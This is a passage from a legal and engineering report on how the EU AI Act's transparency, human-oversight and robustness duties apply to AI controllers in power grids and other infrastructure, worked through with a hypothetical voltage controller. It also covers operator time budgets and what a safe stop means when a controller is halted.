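Two details of the wording support the documentation view. The item on explaining output requires the provider to describe whatever capabilities the system has, without requiring it to have any. Article 13(1) also requires a degree of transparency appropriate "with a view to achieving compliance" with the provider's and deployer's obligations, a phrase that *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) emphasises. On this reading, operators need enough information for the company to meet its legal duties, which may be less than they would like. The survey accepts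 that the two aims overlap when a user has to suspend a risky system.

Others see explanation as part of the duty. Gyevnar and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, treat the instructions as an explainability requirement, but one that the provider fulfils before the system runs. They also point to Article 14(4)(c), which mentions "interpretation tools and methods". Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, count Articles 13 and 14 together as one of three layers of explanation duties. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) comes closest to reading the duty as covering individual outputs. It proposes cards that explain each output and state the limits of the explanation. It argues that these cards could help providers comply with Article 13, which is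 a weaker claim than that Article 13 requires them.

A better textual argument for explanation is that Article 13(1) regulates how the provider designs the system, so a long manual cannot make up for output that nobody can interpret. A controller's output consists of single actions, and a general description may not be enough to interpret an unusual one.

The Act's explicit right to an explanation of individual decisions, in Article 86, belongs to the people those decisions affect. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* notes that the right excludes critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III). A household that lost power because of a controller's mistake could not use it. Even where the right applies, *Transparency towards Stakeholders* interprets it as covering the AI's role and the content of the decision, not the underlying logic. The exclusion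 somewhat supports the documentation view, since the legislators required explanations of single decisions elsewhere and left infrastructure out. But it is not conclusive, because Article 86 exists to protect affected people, while Article 13 exists to help companies use a system properly.

The documentation view seems the better reading of Article 13 on its own. In practice the two camps disagree less than they seem to, because several supporters of that view find a duty to explain outputs in Article 14. Maxwell and Dumas thought the draft might indirectly require local explanations, since a person can seldom understand a particular output without one. Moreira and colleagues go further and read Article 14(4) as creating a duty to explain outputs to the deployer.

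Such explanations may not be useful. Busuioc and colleagues (2023), in *Reclaiming transparency*, object that a provider's own explanations let it shape what outsiders see, with no external check on their accuracy. Explanations can mislead even when the provider is honest. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* tests SHAP, a popular method that splits a prediction into contributions from each input, on a model that predicts heart disease. In one example, the SHAP plot suggested that the predicted risk would rise if the patient were older, when it would have fallen. The plot showed only the contribution of age, but the contributions of other inputs also changed with age. An operator could make the same mistake with an explanation that singled out one substation's voltage. Experiments with operators, discussed later, are a better guide to whether explanations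 help in practice.

### Instructions for the example controller

The table outlines what a careful provider that adopted the documentation view might write for the hypothetical voltage controller. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Keep ten named substations between 0.95 and 1.05 times nominal voltage. Not for restoring the grid after a blackout. |
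| Expected accuracy | In simulation, corrected all voltages within ten minutes in 99 per cent of cases with every line in service and 95 per cent with one line out. |
| Conditions that reduce accuracy | Wrong or delayed readings, two or more lines out, other automatic voltage control nearby. |
| Circumstances that may endanger people | Falling voltage when most taps have reached their end positions. The relays do not protect against low voltage. |
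| Explaining the output | The screen shows each action with the readings at that moment. The system cannot report why it chose the action. |
| Interpreting the output | One tap step should change the local voltage by about 0.0125. If three steps leave a reading unchanged, suspect the sensor. |
| Input and training data | Readings no more than ten seconds old. Training covered demand from 30 to 110 per cent of the yearly average, with at most one line out. |
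| Planned changes | Retraining every March on the previous year's data. |
| Human oversight | An off switch in the control room. Local regulators then move the taps, and reactors stay as they are until an operator switches them. |
| Maintenance | Sensor checks twice a year, monthly software updates, expected lifetime of eight years. |
| Logs | One entry a minute with readings, action and operating mode. Instructions for exporting and reading the entries. |

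### A faulty sensor

Sensors fail often enough that a provider could hardly call a wrong reading unforeseeable, so omitting this row would probably breach the accuracy item. With these instructions, operators would know in advance how to recognise a wrong reading and that it leads to bad actions.

In the earlier example of the stuck sensor, the controller appears to be correcting a low voltage, and its actions look right for the first minute or two. After the third step, the reading should have risen by almost 0.04 but has not moved. The true voltage has by then risen from 1.00 to about 1.04, still just within the limit, so an operator who remembers the three-step rule can act before the voltage goes too high.

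A less careful provider might leave that rule out and argue that the list of actions is enough. Article 13 does not expressly require a description of how a fault will look on the screen, though one would fit naturally under the item on interpreting output. A local explanation would be less useful here than the rule, because "Raised the tap because substation 4 read 0.94" correctly describes what the controller did but misrepresents the state of the grid. The log would contain the same wrong value, so engineers would need readings from neighbouring substations to work out what happened.

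### A grid state missing from training

If a storm disconnects two lines and voltages start to fall, the operator can see both outages on the screen. An operator who knows from the instructions that the controller was trained with only one line out would then have a clear reason to distrust it. This requires the limit to be stated in the instructions at the desk, not deep in the engineers' manual.

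The case is harder when the provider has not noticed the gap. The Grid Mind program got its perfect score in tests that included no low voltages, and a provider could truthfully report such a score under the accuracy item. Operators could find the problem only from the test data, and Article 13 requires information about that data only "when appropriate". The provider must also disclose "foreseeable" circumstances, which arguably include gaps it should have found, but operators would learn that it had breached this duty only after the system failed.

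During the event, the operator would see voltages falling while the controller moved taps, perhaps repeating one action or cycling through a few. The operator could tell that the actions were not helping, but not whether the controller was making a slow correction or had no useful response. An alarm that sounded when the readings left the range covered in training would help with some gaps. The provider would have to describe any such alarm among the oversight measures, but Article 13 does not expressly require one. An authority could argue that operators cannot interpret the output without it, but no court has yet considered that argument.

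### Two controllers working against each other

Suppose the neighbouring network company has replaced its automatic regulator with another provider's AI controller, and the two controllers keep correcting each other across the border.

Article 13 applies to each system separately, so each provider must describe its own controller and the foreseeable circumstances that affect it. A provider can foresee that other automatic controls may be nearby, which is why the table includes a general warning. It can't be expected to know which product the neighbour will buy in two years or how the two products will interact. Each set of instructions could therefore be correct and complete without describing the cycle. Each company also receives only its own provider's instructions, unless the companies agree to exchange them.

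The first company's operator would see the voltage near the border rise after each tap movement and then drop again. The operator could easily think the controller was cycling because it had met an unfamiliar grid state. The neighbour's tap positions would show whether that was the cause, but they may not appear on the operator's screen, and the controller's log covers only its own readings and actions. The quickest way to find out may be to telephone the other control room. Engineers could later compare the two logs if both companies agreed and the clocks matched.

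A company that runs both controllers has both sets of instructions and both logs, so it can test the controllers together before switching them on. Article 13 does not require either provider to run this test for the company.

### Known failure modes under Article 25

Under the amended Article 25, only a company that becomes the new provider of someone else's system, in one of the ways described earlier, can ask for information about the system's "known limitations and failure modes". Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider must also supply sufficient technical documentation and targeted access for testing where the new provider needs them to comply, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

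An ordinary deployer does not benefit from this rule. A network company that substantially modified its voltage controller would be entitled to learn that the original sometimes repeats the same action without effect. If it ran the controller as delivered, it would have to rely on Article 13, which covers limitations of performance and risky circumstances but does not use the term "failure modes". A generous reading of "limitations of performance" would entitle it to most of the same information.

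Article 25(4) covers a provider's suppliers. If the maker of the controller buys a forecasting model, it and the supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that real supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's roles suggest. Neighbouring network companies do not supply each other's controllers, so Article 25 does not help with the conflict at the border.

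The July 2026 amendments also made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines. An original provider can still invoke trade secrets against a new provider, because Article 25(5) protects them. Article 13 contains no such exception, so a provider would find it difficult to justify leaving a known weakness out of the instructions on grounds of confidentiality. The European Commission has a mandate to issue guidelines on both articles and could use them to say whether ordinary deployers should also be told about failure modes.

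## What the oversight duty requires operators to be able to do

Knowing how a controller fails helps operators only if they can also intervene. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Because the duty applies during use, tests before installation and yearly audits cannot satisfy it by themselves.

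The purpose of human oversight under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in normal use or foreseeable misuse. The provision does not mention damaged equipment or lost supply. If the voltage controller wore out a transformer by moving its taps too often, the network company would want its operators to notice, but the provider could argue that Article 14 required no safeguard against this. That argument would be much weaker for a fault that could black out a city, since a long blackout endangers people.

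The paragraph particularly addresses risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This suggests that a provider should fix a known fault where it can, rather than rely on an operator to catch it.

### Built-in safeguards and control-room procedures

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A controller that acts by itself therefore needs stronger measures than an advisory version of the same model. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the voltage controller, the provider would build in an alarm that sounds after three tap steps without effect, and the network company would compare readings from neighbouring substations every hour.

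The wording appears to let a provider rely on the deployer's measures alone, which would save the provider money but leave more work to the control room. The main limit is that such measures must be "appropriate" for the deployer to implement. An instruction to watch the controller's screen all night would be hard to defend as appropriate if a simple alarm could work better.

### The five abilities

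Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things. The table shows how each applies to the hypothetical voltage controller.

| Ability | What the operator might need |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Short instructions at the desk, and a display of how far each voltage moved after each action and how many taps and reactors are left |
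| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias) | Practice with simulated faults, and a voltage reading from a separate sensor |
| (c) Interpret its output correctly | Each action shown with the readings behind it and the change it should produce |
| (d) Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A command that moves a tap back and holds it there |
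| (e) Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | One switch for each device and one for the whole controller, with confirmation that the local regulators have taken over |

The word "enabled" limits what the provider has to achieve. A provider does not breach the article merely because one inattentive operator misses a fault. But if most trained operators would miss the fault, the provider can hardly claim to have enabled them to detect it.

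An override is of little use if it does not last. Suppose the operator suspects the stuck sensor and moves the tap back by hand. The controller still reads 0.94, so it raises the tap again a minute later. The operator was able to reverse the output, as item (d) requires, but the reversal lasted only a minute. The article does not specify how long an override must last.

The Act also does not define "safe state." A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still, but a grid keeps carrying power after its controller stops, so the physical effect of a stop is a separate engineering question.

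Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find the item on automation bias out of place because it singles out one psychological problem when others, such as exhaustion and poor motivation, also weaken oversight. Being aware of a bias also does not remove it. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, suggests a more practical measure in its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025). In a "forced error" mode, available only in test environments, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether its staff notice. A network company could use this mode to rehearse the case of the stuck sensor.

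Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14(4) mentions a system's output but never its input. The omission matters in a control room because when a sensor sticks, the controller responds correctly to the reading it receives, and an operator who studies only the output may find nothing wrong. The reference to anomalies in item (a) probably covers bad inputs, but a provider that worked through the list mechanically could miss them.

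Article 14(5) requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. There are some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The article sets no such rule for infrastructure, so one operator may stop or restart a grid controller. A network company could require a second signature for a restart, but requiring one for a stop would only cause delay.

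### "As appropriate and proportionate"

The five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues read this qualifier to mean that not every high-risk system needs every measure in full, and that what a system needs depends on the individual case.

Some flexibility is necessary. If an AI system closes a valve when it detects a gas leak, an easy override could let an operator keep gas flowing into a burning building, so the provider might reasonably require a key or a confirmation from the site first. For the voltage controller, a provider would probably struggle to justify leaving out any of the five abilities, because local regulators can take over and operators already know how to move taps.

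The qualifier appears only in paragraph 4. Paragraph 1 requires effective oversight without it, which Sterz and colleagues interpret as a minimum threshold. A provider that omits one ability must therefore still show that people can oversee the system effectively with the others.

*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching the Act's controls to the severity and uncertainty of the risks. Under this approach, a new controller with no operating record would need closer oversight than the same product after five years of good performance, even though its worst failure would be just as bad. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, takes a similar approach to automated decision-making (ADM) about individuals. Its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight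 where the risk is high and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere.

Flexibility also creates uncertainty, which technical standards should eventually reduce. But Sterz and colleagues point out that following a standard creates only a presumption of compliance. In a dispute, a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

### What the network company must do

Article 14 governs the product, and Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the network company must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

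In a control room, authority should mean that an operator can stop the controller at any hour without first calling a manager. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of an EDPS report, adds that people in this role should be able to act without fear of repercussions. Support could mean an engineer on call or a second operator during storms. The Act sets no staffing ratio, and Article 26(3) leaves the company free to organise its own resources.

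To the extent that the network company controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. This probably applies to the voltage readings, because network companies usually own the sensors. The phrase suits a data set better than a live measurement, but a reading stuck at 0.94 clearly does not represent a grid at 1.00. If the duty does cover live readings, the network company shares responsibility for the stuck sensor with the provider.

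Article 26(5) requires the company to monitor the system based on the instructions. If the company has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act addresses, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

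Suspension is much more demanding than pressing a stop button. An operator may need to stop the voltage controller for ten minutes, but a suspension could last until the provider finds and corrects the fault, perhaps for months. During that time, the grid would run on fallback control, and operators would have to switch the reactors by hand every night. A company that had cut its night shift because the controller worked well would struggle to comply.

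Article 4, on AI literacy, also covers training. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but since July 2026 they only have to support the development of that literacy. They must take into account people's knowledge and experience and the context of use, according to the new text as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

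The weakening of Article 4 makes little difference to operators who oversee a high-risk controller, because Article 26 still requires them to have the necessary competence and training. It matters more for tools outside the high-risk class, because Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply to them. If an outage-warning tool is not high-risk, for example, Article 4 is the Act's main provision on preparing operators to use it.

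### Robustness and backup

An operator can stop a controller safely only if something else can take over. Article 15, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It fits the cycle between two controllers at a border better than anything in Article 13. A provider could respond by making its controller pause and raise an alarm after reversing the same tap several times.

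Article 15 makes backup optional. Providers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness rules.

For many networks, however, Article 14 removes much of that choice. If voltages would drift outside their limits when left uncontrolled, the controller needs a fallback to halt in a safe state. AESIA similarly recommends that every high-risk system have a means of immediate deactivation and a continuity plan that lets the underlying process recover. The fallback regulators in the example belong to the network company, so the provider would have to specify them as a measure for the deployer and warn that the off switch depends on them.

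Article 15 also addresses feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. A voltage controller that its provider retrains each March on the past year's data learns partly from the results of its own actions. If it rarely used the reactors, the new data would contain little evidence of when using them would have worked better. It is debatable whether yearly retraining counts as continuing to learn, but it carries the same risk.

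### Approving, watching or being able to override

The Act does not specify whether an operator must approve each of a controller's actions in advance, watch the controller as it works, or only be able to override it.

AESIA comes closest to requiring human approval. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It advises against full automation with later review because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. But it acknowledges that approving every action is often impossible, and it lets the deployer decide the level of autonomy. Its examples are an insulin pump and a system for granting public aid, where a doctor or an official has time to consider each case.

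The Act's text gives little support to a general requirement that people approve a system's output before it takes effect. Article 14(3) treats autonomy as varying among high-risk systems. The item on automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that inform or recommend, which implies that other systems act by themselves. The Act explicitly requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it in biometric identification, which suggests that the legislators would have stated a broader requirement if they had wanted one.

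Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, takes the most permissive view, that Article 14 requires someone who can override the system but does not require anyone to be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, considers this a weakness because regulators can hardly observe such an ability. They can check that a company assigned and trained someone, but this is poor evidence that the person could step in.

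Bauer cites the draft classification guidelines in support, but the cited passage concerns whether a system is high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, the guidelines make human oversight a condition of compliance for high-risk systems, but that requirement does not settle how close the oversight must be.

The Act requires more than the ability to override the system. Article 14(4) also requires that people be able to "duly monitor" the system and detect anomalies, and Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign people to oversight and to monitor its operation. The best interpretation is that the provider must make both monitoring and overriding possible, and the company must ensure that someone actually monitors. How continuously they monitor depends on the risk.

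Alarms can help with this, but they should not all come from the controller. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025) lists as a myth the belief that automated decision-making systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations. Most of these systems cannot accurately detect their own limits.

### What each reading means for the voltage controller

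If the operator had to approve each action, the screen would show the proposed tap step, the reading behind it, the expected result and a reading from an independent sensor. If the operator did not respond, the controller would do nothing. In the stuck-sensor case, an attentive operator could reject the first step.

Checking every proposed action could take up too much of an operator's time. If the controller proposed an action every minute and each check took 20 seconds, the operator would spend 20 minutes of every hour on approvals. Three such controllers would take up all of the operator's time. The controller often does nothing on a quiet night, so there would be fewer proposals to check then, but the company would need extra staff for busy periods. Without them, operators would probably start approving proposals without checking them properly.

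If the operator only had to watch, the controller would act at once and the screen would show trends instead of requests. A useful display would compare the expected and measured effect of each action, count the remaining taps and reactors, and show the neighbouring company's tap positions. Staffing a desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four 40-hour jobs before holidays, illness and training. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also notes that humans are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Other tasks could help the operator stay alert, but they would take attention away from the controller.

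If the ability to override were enough, the existing shift could manage with an off switch, a few alarms and an indicator that the fallback regulators are ready. This is the cheapest arrangement, but it depends heavily on the right alarms. The stuck reading of 0.94 is below the lower limit, so an ordinary low-voltage alarm would sound, and the controller would appear right to keep raising the tap. To recognise the problem, the operator would need a separate alarm for tap steps that don't change the reading, which exists only if someone foresaw this kind of fault.

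Under the interpretation this report favours, the operator would check a purpose-built summary at set intervals, rely on independent alarms between checks, and have the authority to stop the controller without anyone else's approval. Whether this leaves enough time to act depends on how fast the grid can deteriorate.

### Conditions for effective oversight

The Act does not define "effective". Sterz and colleagues start from the aim of reducing risk and argue that oversight is effective only if the person doing it meets four conditions:

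- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk, the available actions and their likely results.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and carry it out, which extreme tiredness or boredom may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

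Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. An unattractive option, such as halting a production line for no reason, is still a real one if the button works. A grid operator's off switch can fall between these cases. If the company has let the fallback regulators deteriorate, the switch will stop the controller, but the voltage may still collapse, leaving the operator with no way to reduce the risk.

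Most of the conditions correspond to something in the Act. Sterz and colleagues match the power to override and stop with causal power and self-control, and the items on understanding and interpretation with epistemic access. The Act has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, although the threat of fines gives companies a reason to comply. This gap could matter in practice because an operator who must write a report after every override may let a doubtful action pass, a problem Sterz and colleagues also foresee. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about interface design, suggests that satisfying and motivating work could encourage better intentions.

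Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave their conditions vague about degree. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the context, and they do not specify how much effectiveness is enough. Companies can therefore use the framework to identify what is missing, but authorities would need another basis for setting the minimum.

Gaube and colleagues divide the knowledge requirement into three conditions. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. In the earlier examples, the stuck sensor hides the true voltage, a busy operator may not notice that the controller is repeating a useless action, and an operator could easily misread the cause of the border cycle. A better explanation of the controller's decisions would not solve all three problems.

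### Green's critique and the replies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that oversight rules can do harm. Green examined 41 policies, including the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. People often accept wrong recommendations and override correct ones, and explanations can increase their trust in a wrong answer.

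According to Green, a rule that relies on such oversight creates a false sense of security. Because a person is supposedly there to catch errors, an agency can adopt a flawed system that it would otherwise have to improve or reject. The rule also shifts blame to that person. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the system's suppliers blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because the chief chose and the suppliers sold a technology known to have low accuracy on Black faces.

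The same could happen in a control room. A network company might install a controller that operators cannot diagnose in time, cite the off switch as its safeguard and, after a blackout, discipline the operator for pressing it too late. Sterz and colleagues regard causal power, epistemic access and self-control as necessary for moral responsibility, so on their account an operator who could not have known what was wrong was not morally responsible for failing to prevent the blackout.

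Green's evidence does not transfer directly to infrastructure, because much of it concerns judges, police officers and welfare staff. Grid operators usually have less time to decide than judges do, but they can see within a minute or so whether a transformer tap change altered the voltage, while a judge may never learn whether detaining someone was a mistake.

Green also draws on an older argument about automation that applies to any network. Companies automate a task because the machine does it better than people, and then ask people to check the machine. The argument holds only partly for the voltage controller. Choosing the best action for ten substations is hard, but operators can easily check whether a voltage rose after a tap step if the sensor works. Judging whether the controller is using up its reserves too early is much harder.

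Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on oversight is mixed, since people do sometimes catch automated errors, and that critics should define when oversight is effective before dismissing it. They argue that it often fails for reasons designers and employers can correct, such as missing information or an exhausting job. This is a fair answer to a blanket rejection, but it does not show that operators in a particular control room meet the conditions for effective oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, concede part of Green's point, warning that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

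Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight is sometimes impossible and that bad designs give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They propose spreading the work over several layers. People on shift oversee single actions, developers or engineers look for patterns over days or weeks, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. This would not help an operator facing a new fault during a shift, but it would help with the controller that uses up its taps and reactors by early evening, because an engineer reviewing a month of tap positions would see the reserves run out day after day.

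Green proposes a stricter remedy. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain approval after a public review.

The Act does not require public approval of this kind, but a strict reading of Article 14(1) would produce part of the same result. If trained operators cannot effectively oversee a high-risk controller, its design does not comply, even with an off switch. Authorities would have to require providers to demonstrate that oversight is effective. If they accepted an off switch and a training certificate as proof, Green's criticism would apply to Article 14 as well.

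## Engineering analysis of time and safe stopping

An operator can prevent harm from a failing controller only by finishing before the harm occurs. That means noticing the failure, working out the cause, choosing a response, carrying it out and waiting for it to take effect:

time to notice + diagnose + decide + act + see an effect < time until harm

Both sides of the inequality are measured from the start of the fault, which may be long before the first alarm. A network company can shorten the left side with better alarms and training, and lengthen the right side with a larger tank, spare line capacity or a limit on how far a controller may move a setting.

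An operator needs enough time to intervene, but time alone is not sufficient. Gaube and colleagues also ask whether an intervention is available, suits the risk, and is acceptable in effort, cost and danger. For example, an operator may have fifteen minutes to relieve a line but no power station to turn down.

### Falling frequency

European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), and the large generators turn in step with that frequency. When a power station trips, demand exceeds supply. The energy stored in the rotating machines covers the gap at first, so they slow down and the frequency falls. *System dynamic and operational challenges* (2020), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission companies, gives a formula for the initial rate, which amounts to:

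rate of fall = f₀ × (lost power / rated power) / (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, and the rated power is the combined rating of all the generators running. H measures inertia as the number of seconds the energy in the rotating machines could supply the full rated power. If a grid with H = 4 seconds loses 10 per cent of its power, the frequency falls at 50 × 0.10 / 8 = 0.625 Hz per second.

In continental Europe, relays must start to disconnect customers at 49 Hz. The frequency would fall to that level in 1 / 0.625 = 1.6 seconds if nothing else responded. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), the EU's code for grid emergencies, requires the relays to disconnect 5 per cent of demand at that point and 45 per cent in total by 48 Hz, in at least six steps. In this example, the first step would roughly halve the gap between supply and demand, so the frequency would fall about half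 as fast.

The result depends heavily on inertia, which wind and solar plants mostly do not provide. *Extensive frequency response and inertia analysis under high renewable energy source integration* (2020) cites 2 to 3 seconds as the minimum for the inertia constant H. If H were 2 seconds, the same loss would leave 0.8 seconds.

A 10 per cent loss is extreme for continental Europe, where grid companies plan for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. If the generators running were rated at 300,000 MW, a 3,000 MW loss would be 1 per cent, and the frequency would take 16 seconds to fall to 49 Hz even without the reserves that normally respond. Much larger shortfalls arise when the grid splits into islands, because an island that was importing power loses its imports at once. ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia* (2023) counts five major splits in 20 years. In many of the possible future splits it simulated, the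 frequency of at least one island would change faster than 1 Hz per second, and there were more such cases for 2040 than for 2030.

Nobody can diagnose a fault in 1.6 seconds, so an operator can neither approve nor override a response in that time. People can decide beforehand which relays act, at what frequency and on which customers. Afterwards, they can restore the supply and check whether the relays worked as they should have.

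### An overloaded line

A power line that carries too much current heats up gradually, so it can tolerate a moderate overload for a while. The *Explanatory Note on "Rules for Coordination and Congestion Management"* (2019) from Elia, the Belgian grid company, gives a typical limit of up to 115 to 120 per cent overload for a quarter of an hour. Under its operating rules, Elia may wait for a fault and respond afterwards only if suitable measures will still be available and can be completed within the permitted time. Otherwise it must act before a fault occurs.

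Suppose a line trips and pushes its neighbour to 115 per cent. The operator takes one minute to notice, three to diagnose and two to decide on reducing the output of nearby wind farms. *Congestion management within a multi-service scheduling coordination scheme for large battery storage* (Straub, Maeght et al., 2018) reports that the French grid company RTE can usually carry out such a reduction in about five minutes. With one more minute to confirm the effect, the operator needs 12 of the 15 minutes.

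If an AI controller first spends four minutes on measures that don't work, the total comes to 16 minutes and leaves no margin. A company that lets a controller try before the operator should therefore set a deadline for it, here at most three minutes after the fault.

Heavier overloads leave less time to respond. Straub and colleagues describe a line in western France with a summer limit of 77 MW for continuous use. After a fault, a flow of up to 82 MW leaves time for slower measures such as reducing wind output. Between 82 and 111 MW, only fast measures such as charging a battery work in time, and above 111 MW the line disconnects immediately. *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (2018) gives an example in which a line tolerates an overload for one minute, then disconnects automatically if the overload persists. An operator might therefore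 approve the controller's actions at 80 MW, but at 100 MW could do little more than watch the controller and take over the slower measures.

### A draining water tank

A tank holding 5,000 cubic metres of water will be empty in 10 hours if it loses 500 cubic metres an hour more than it receives. If the town must keep 1,500 cubic metres for firefighting, the operator has seven hours to act. That is enough time to approve every change in the pumping schedule, telephone an engineer or send someone to read the level at the site.

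If an AI controller stops the pumps because of a wrong level reading, and staff compare that reading with the real level only every 12 hours, the tank can run dry between checks. An alarm fed by the same sensor would not help because it would receive the same wrong reading. A separate float switch set at half full would give the operator two hours before the water fell to the firefighting reserve. Other faults in the same network are much faster. For example, closing a valve abruptly can send a damaging pressure surge along a pipe within seconds.

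The voltage controller with the stuck sensor leaves the operator far less time than the tank does. An operator who recognises the fault after the third tap step has less than two minutes to act, and getting a colleague's permission could take all of that time.

### What happens when a controller stops

When an operator switches off a controller, the equipment it was controlling can do one of three things.

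When a controller stops, taps, valves or pumps can stay as it left them, which is safe only while conditions stay roughly the same. A shunt reactor that was holding the voltage down at 3 a.m. will still be doing so at 7 a.m., when demand is rising and the voltage needs support.

The settings can also return to a default that engineers chose in advance, such as a closed gas valve or a stopped pump. A closed valve is the right default for a gas leak in a building. Stopping the pump protects it but also starts the 10-hour countdown in the tank.

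Control can also pass to a fallback, either simpler automation or a person. This usually keeps the service running, but the fallback can share the original fault. If the local regulators in the voltage example use the same stuck sensor, they will also get a reading of 0.94 and keep raising the voltage. Pressing the off switch would not stop the rise, and the operator would have to lock the tap by hand instead.

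Halting an AI system can itself be dangerous where a network needs continuous balancing. Inertia covers a mismatch between supply and demand only briefly, after which supply or demand must change. Suppose an AI controller manages batteries that supply 2 per cent of a grid's power. If the batteries drop to zero when the controller stops, an operator who stops it causes a sudden loss of 2 per cent of the grid's supply. With an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, the frequency falls from 50 Hz at 0.125 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in eight seconds unless other reserves respond.

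Freezing the batteries at their last output avoids the sudden loss, but they no longer follow demand and eventually run out. The 12 MW, 24 MWh battery that Straub and colleagues studied lasts two hours at full output. For this controller, the "safe state" in the Act's stop requirement means that something else is already balancing the grid.

### Requirements for a workable stop

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise infrastructure companies to ensure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. They also recommend setting thresholds for switching away from the AI system, for example when its performance drops too far, and adding ways to bypass or replace it to existing safety and incident procedures.

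A fallback needs testing under realistic conditions. A company could run the grid on its local regulators for one shift a month, including at least one busy shift, and check that the regulators have their own sensors and power supply. A test on a quiet Sunday would show that the switch works, but not whether the regulators can handle demand on a winter evening.

The transfer also has to be smooth. Suppose the voltage controller is holding all ten substations at 1.03 and the fallback regulators have a fixed target of 1.00. At transfer, every regulator would start to lower its tap by two or three steps, and the voltage would drop across the whole area. Control engineers avoid this with "bumpless transfer", in which the fallback starts from the present settings and moves gradually to its own.

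Operators need practice running the network without the AI system. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. This affects the time condition, because an operator who last switched reactors by hand three years ago will take longer to decide and act. Monthly shifts on fallback control would provide some of that practice.

The company should also set its thresholds so that the controller hands over while the operator still has options. If the controller hands over only when every transformer tap is at its end position, the operator has nothing left to adjust. Handing over with two steps left on each transformer would trigger more handovers, some of them unnecessary, but the operator could still adjust the taps.

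Stopping only part of a system is sometimes better than stopping all of it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that a system waiting for a person to approve one action should continue with any actions that don't depend on that approval. Similarly, a voltage controller could keep running at nine substations while the operator locks the tap at the tenth. Because the substations share a grid, the controller must account for no longer being able to move the locked tap.

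### The separate monitor in traffic signals

Traffic signals have a stopping mechanism that would not work for most grid controllers. A conflict monitor, separate from the controller that times the lights, can force a junction into a flashing or dark state in less than a second, regardless of the controller's commands.

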